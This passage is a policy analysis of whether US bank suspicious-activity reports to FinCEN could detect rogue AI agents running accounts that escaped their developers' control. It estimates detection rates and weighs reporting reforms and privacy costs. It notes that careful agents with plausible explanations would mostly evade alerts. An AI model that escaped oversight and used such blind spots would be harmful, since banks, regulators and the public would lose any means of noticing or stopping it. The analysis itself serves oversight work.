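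The press can be fast because an executive can describe a problem as soon as the bank sees it, without waiting for anyone to label and count reports. But outsiders can't check much of what they read. The Axios story had no totals, and banks that want to keep outside software away from their customers' accounts have a commercial reason to stress the danger. FinCEN's totals have errors too, and the agency warns that the sums in SARs may include lawful transactions, failed attempts, double counting and typing mistakes. But its trend analyses at least give the number of reports, and the smuggling study explains how FinCEN selected them.

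Journalists can also learn only what their sources have recognised. If a bank mistakes a rogue AI agent for an ordinary identity thief, its executives won't tell reporters that an AI was involved.

A news story can also lead FinCEN to publish information. If FinCEN took as long to respond to the Axios story as it took to repeat the Associated Press's report on chatbots, it would publish an alert on AI agents in about November 2027. A trend analysis with the first public count of SARs about AI agents might follow 19 months later, as with mail theft, or 36 months later, as with crypto investment scams. The count would then appear between mid-2029 and late 2030. Political pressure could make this much faster. FinCEN had a figure for suspected student-aid fraud, $270 million, within about three months of asking banks to label reports of it.

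## An estimate of how much would be seen, and what would raise it

Nobody knows how many accounts rogue AI agents hold, if any. But a rough calculation can estimate what share of such accounts would appear in a report that someone might recognise as involving an AI agent.

### From 1,000 accounts to three reports

Suppose rogue agents run 1,000 accounts and crypto wallets. The rates in this example are illustrations, not measurements.

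1. Half of the accounts are at firms with a duty to report, which leaves 500. Most of the others are self-custodied wallets.
2. Of those 500, 30% raise an alert, which leaves 150.
3. Firms file SARs on 20% of the accounts with alerts, which makes 30 reports.
4. In 10% of the reports, the filer mentions that software may have been involved. That makes three.

FinCEN receives about 4.8 million SARs a year, so the 30 reports would be one in 160,000 and the three would be one in 1.6 million. A text search could easily find the three, but only if the filers had used words the searcher thought of. The other 27 could be accurate accounts of identity theft or odd transfers and still give a reader no reason to suspect that software was involved.

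Together, the second and third rates mean that firms report 6% of the rogue accounts they hold. This happens to match the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large banks, in which a median of roughly 6% of customers rated "high risk" were the subject of a SAR in 2017. However, a bank would probably not rate a quiet freelance translator as high risk, so 6% may be too high. Law enforcement made follow-up inquiries about only 0.3% of the high-risk customers. At that rate, it would ask about one or two of the 500 accounts.

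An agent with many accounts is easier to catch than these figures suggest. If it has twenty accounts at reporting firms, each with an independent 6% chance of a report, there is about a 71% chance that at least one firm reports it. The chance that at least one report mentions software is only about 11%.

### Which step matters most

The estimate is the product of the rates, so doubling any one of them doubles it. The rates differ in how uncertain they are and how far they could rise. The table changes one rate at a time and holds the others fixed.

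| Step | Example | Low | High | Reports that mention software, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account is at a reporting firm | 50% | 20% | 90% | 1.2 to 5.4 |
| Account raises an alert | 30% | 5% | 60% | 0.5 to 6 |
| Alert leads to a SAR | 20% | 4% | 50% | 0.6 to 7.5 |
| SAR mentions software | 10% | 1% | 80% | 0.3 to 24 |

The expected number of useful reports is 0.004 with every rate at its low value and 216 with every rate at its high value. That range is too wide for the estimate to predict much, but the estimate helps show where a change would have the most effect.

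Only the 4% figure, the ratio of SARs to alerts at the 19 banks, comes from a source. Using it would reduce the 30 reports to six. The true rate for rogue agents could be higher, because many ordinary alerts concern harmless cash deposits, or lower, because a patient agent has a plausible explanation for everything.

The last step has the widest range and is probably the easiest to improve, since it depends largely on whether anyone has asked filers to mention software. But even if every filer mentioned it, there would be only 30 reports, and getting more would require improving an earlier step.

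Improving the first step looks politically difficult. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling Effect* (2026) links FinCEN's October withdrawal of its two crypto proposals to public objections. The third step could get worse, because the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, has asked FinCEN to reconsider the dollar thresholds for SARs. According to GAO, doubling the thresholds for SARs and cash reports would have cut banks' SARs by 21% in 2018. A cut of that size, spread evenly, would leave about 24 of the 30 reports, but accounts with small balances would lose a larger share of their reports.

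Careless agents would also be reported more often than careful ones, which the averages don't show. Suppose half of the 500 accounts have a 55% chance of raising an alert and the other half a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but more than nine in ten reports would be about the careless half. Investigators who studied those reports would learn little about the careful agents.

Banks could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Arnold wants regulators to require large institutions to have certified testers regularly use AI to attack their screening systems. If the testers also had an AI agent run a hundred ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the analysts, the bank could count how many accounts raised alerts and how many draft reports mentioned software.

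### Lawful agents and the base-rate problem

Most agent-run accounts will belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose there are a million of these and 1,000 rogue ones, all at reporting firms. Monitoring software flags 1% of the lawful accounts and 30% of the rogue ones, which gives 10,000 lawful accounts and 300 rogue ones. The rogue share is:

300 ÷ (300 + 10,000) ≈ 2.9%

An analyst would have to review about 34 flagged accounts to find one rogue agent. The software flags rogue accounts at thirty times the rate of lawful ones, but lawful accounts outnumber rogue ones by a thousand to one.

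Raising fewer false alarms would help more than catching more rogue agents. If the software flagged every rogue account, the rogue share of flagged accounts would rise only to 9%. If it still flagged 30% of rogue accounts but only 0.1% of lawful ones, the share would rise to 23%. If lawful agents became ten times as common, with the original error rates, the share would fall to 0.3%. Requiring a second sign, such as one login address shared by accounts in different names, could remove many false alarms.

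The extra work would be manageable. At the average workload in the 2017 survey, 10,300 alerts would occupy about nine people for a year. Keeping analysts attentive would be harder, because an analyst who has just closed 33 false alarms will be tempted to close the next alert too.

Lawful users could be worse off. If firms again filed SARs on 20% of the flagged accounts, they would report 60 rogue accounts and 2,000 lawful ones. The lawful customers wouldn't know about the reports and couldn't correct them.

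### A key term for suspected autonomous agents

The table shows how three possible changes might affect the original estimate of 30 reports, three of which mention software. The assumed effects of the first two changes are guesses.

| Change | Assumed effect | SARs on rogue accounts | SARs that mention software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key term, with an alert that lists warning signs | 40% of accounts raise alerts; half of the SARs mention software | 40 | 20 |
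| Required question on the form | Half of the SARs mention software | 30 | 15 |
| Analysis across banks | 26% more accounts raise alerts | 38 | 4 |

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a key term for AI agents, although FinCEN could create one without changing the form or the law. Institutions can adopt such terms widely. After FinCEN introduced one for crypto investment scams in 2023, its analysis of those scams drew on reports from about 1,300 institutions, according to The Record. A term for AI agents would probably get less use, because scam victims often tell the bank what happened, and an account run by an agent may have no victim to report it.

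The strongest objection is that banks would use the term for every customer with an AI assistant. Something similar has happened with marijuana businesses, which are legal in many states but not federally. Since 2014, FinCEN has asked banks to file SARs on these businesses and label each report with one of three phrases. "Marijuana limited" means that the business appears to comply with state law and raises none of the concerns on FinCEN's list. In the data covered by Marijuana Moment's *Federal Agency Issues Update On Marijuana Banking Trends As Trump Weighs Rescheduling*, 80% of the reports used that phrase. According to the law firm Harris Sliwoski's *Cannabis Banking*, a bank must file within 30 days of taking on such a customer and every 90 days after that, but law enforcement doesn't appear to act on the data.

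FinCEN could avoid much of this by limiting the term to accounts that software seems to control and where the bank can't identify a responsible person. Letting an AI agent pay a bill isn't a federal crime, as selling marijuana is, so a bank would have no duty to report it.

### A checkbox or a required question

There seems to be no public proposal for a checkbox about AI agents either. The closest precedent may be the category for elder financial exploitation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau searched for reports with that box ticked or some form of the word "elder" in the "Other" field, and found about 185,000 from April 2013 to December 2017, according to a webinar by CFPB (2019). A researcher could count reports about AI agents the same way.

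Annual filings on elder exploitation quadrupled over that period. The Office for Victims of Crime's *Financial Institutions Report Widespread Elder Financial Abuse* lists the new category on the form as one possible reason, along with an ageing population and a rise in abuse. Adding a box for AI agents would create the same uncertainty about why filings rose.

Filers can overlook an optional box, but a required question, such as whether software seems to have started the transactions, would make every filer consider the possibility. At one minute per report, it would add 80,000 hours of work a year across 4.8 million reports. The main objection is that most filers wouldn't know the answer. Many would choose "unknown", and others might tick "yes" for a payroll program. The question would work better if banks' security teams passed their login records to filers, but that would take more than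 a minute per report.

### Published counts

Publishing the number of reports about AI agents wouldn't directly change the estimate, but it would let outsiders see whether banks were finding any. FinCEN can publish counts in some detail, as it has for marijuana. Those figures are broken down by quarter and state, with 3,812 reports from California and 424 from Oregon for the last three months of 2024.

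Harris Sliwoski says requests under the Freedom of Information Act have always driven FinCEN's releases of those figures, and that regular quarterly reporting seemed to stop in 2022. If that is right, a researcher might be able to get a count for a future AI key term by filing a request.

No one seems to have proposed regular counts for AI agents. More broadly, Anthony (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses FinCEN in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* of breaking the law by withholding data needed to evaluate the Bank Secrecy Act, and says comprehensive reports were due five years ago.

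Publishing counts would cost little once a label existed, but small counts could reveal who had been reported. If FinCEN published a count of one for Wyoming, an agent with a single account there could guess that its bank had reported it. FinCEN could publish only national totals and withhold any figure below ten, but that would hide the three reports in the original example.

### A formal link with AI safety institutes

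An AI safety institute could give FinCEN technical signs of a known rogue agent, such as login addresses, to help it find some of the 27 reports that don't mention software. If half of those reports contain a login address, and the institute could supply half of those addresses, FinCEN would find about seven more reports. That would more than triple the number of recognisable reports without asking anything more of the banks.

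It isn't clear whether anyone has formally proposed linking FIUs with AI safety institutes. Some of Arnold's recommendations come close, such as a working group on North Korea's use of AI to evade sanctions, but none would link the two. The link would need an agreement and a few staff with the right clearances, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

A more serious objection is that Congress created these reports for fighting crime and protecting national security, not for supervising software. An institute interested in how agents behave might want to search for all of them, including one that a bookkeeper uses. A written agreement could limit searches to agents that had escaped their developer's control or were linked to a crime. That would protect lawful users but miss agents that no one had discovered yet.

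### Legal protection for banks that warn developers

A warning to an AI developer doesn't depend on a SAR. In the example, 150 accounts raise alerts and banks report only 30, so banks might know something about the other 120 but tell nobody. If staff recognised software in a tenth of the 150 cases and warned the developer each time, there would be 15 warnings, compared with three SARs that mention software.

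According to Pape (2026), in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, the Bank Policy Institute welcomed FinCEN's June clarification of section 314(b), which protects banks that share suspicions with one another, but wants Congress to write the protection into law. It is unclear whether anyone has proposed extending this protection to AI developers. Arnold wants regulators to explore a different safe harbour, for banks that use AI models whose decisions the banks can't explain.

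Such a law would cost the government little. Developers would need a secure way to receive the warnings and staff to answer them. The strongest objection is probably that an innocent customer could lose access to an AI service because of a mistaken tip and be unable to sue the bank. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting banks only for sharing technical details, not for sharing the customer's name.

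### Privacy-preserving analysis across banks

This idea has the most support. Arnold proposes a "National Security Data Enclave", where banks could pool transaction data from several countries after replacing customers' names with codes. FinCEN's proposed programme rule would give banks credit for using federated learning effectively, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. In federated learning, each bank trains a shared model on its own customers' records and passes on only its changes to the model, so the records never leave the bank.

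The 26% in the table comes from Project Hertha, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Arnold reports that its AI models were 26% better at identifying criminal behaviour that was new to them. In the example, that improvement adds only about one report that mentions software. The gain could be much larger for an agent with accounts at twenty banks, because a shared model might detect what the accounts have in common. This matters because, as The Record notes of FinCEN's scam study, each institution typically saw only one phase of a scam.

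Such systems are expensive to build and need agreement among competitors and, if the data comes from several countries, among governments. Arnold's enclave would also be limited to models that detect the financing of weapons programmes, so using it to find rogue agents would require a wider mandate. The strongest objection is that a shared model spreads its mistakes, so a lawful customer whose habits look odd to one bank could look odd to all of them and be unable to find another.

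### Objections to wider reporting

Critics of the reporting system doubt that more reports would be useful. Anthony estimates that only about 275 IRS criminal investigations began with a Bank Secrecy Act report in fiscal 2025, out of 28.7 million filed. This comparison understates how often SARs lead to investigations, because most of the 28.7 million were routine cash reports, while the 275 appears to count only investigations that began with a SAR. Counting only SARs, the rate is still low, at roughly one IRS investigation for every 17,500 reports. At that rate, the 30 reports in the example would have about a 0.2% chance of starting one.

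Defenders reply that reports are useful in other ways. FinCEN says 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to SARs or cash reports. The teams that read SARs without a particular suspect in mind seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to IRS (2026). In a FinCEN survey, 91% of users who responded said the data had revealed something they didn't know, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

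Much of this value comes from adding to what investigators already know about a suspect. Anthony recounts that a former FinCEN director asked what the FBI used the data for and learned that it was a good place to find a verified name and address. If the suspect is a rogue AI agent, the name might be stolen and the address might not help investigators.

Some of the critics' evidence comes from outside the United States. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) report in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* that Danish firms filed more than 80,000 reports in 2023 and that fewer than half received any follow-up. They also cite research that found little evidence that laundering money had become harder or more expensive.

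Banks have an incentive to file too many reports. In *More SARs, not better ones*, for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Butler (2026) writes that regulators punish missed and late reports, but no bank has faced serious consequences for filing too many. Butler expects banks' own AI agents to cause a surge in filings over the next two to four years. More filing might catch more rogue agents' accounts, but if all reports doubled, those about rogue agents would still be the same small share of the total. Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* says many reports already describe unusual but lawful conduct and leave out information investigators need.

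Each extra report also takes staff time. SARs take an average of 21.41 hours to complete, about ten times FinCEN's estimate, according to a Bank Policy Institute survey reported by the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. At that rate, the 2,060 reports in the base-rate example would take about 44,000 hours, or 735 hours for each rogue account reported. A key term avoids most of this work if banks add it only to reports they would have filed anyway.

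Anthony's privacy objection is harder to answer. If reports mainly help after someone has noticed a crime, Anthony argues, police should get a warrant for the records instead. That works well when police know whose records they want, but with an unknown agent they don't, and a SAR may be the only thing that points to the account. The estimate suggests that SARs would rarely help in this way, which is a weak reason to collect information on many more lawful customers. Adding better technical detail to existing reports is easier to defend.

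Wider reporting could also lead banks to close lawful customers' accounts. In about 13% of the marijuana reports, the bank states that it has ended the relationship, according to Harris Sliwoski. If banks closed the same share of the 2,000 lawful accounts in the base-rate example, 260 customers would lose their accounts, about four for every rogue account reported. FinCEN could tell banks that a customer's use of an AI agent is not in itself a reason to file a report or close an account.

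Banks now have a reason to be careful about closing accounts. A 2025 executive order directed regulators to look for banks that had restricted customers' access because of their politics, religion or "lawful business activity", and in June 2026 federal prosecutors reportedly sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks, according to Gibson Dunn. A company that lets an agent pay its suppliers could argue that this is lawful business activity. A bank that closed the company's account only because it used an agent this way might have to explain the decision to its regulator.
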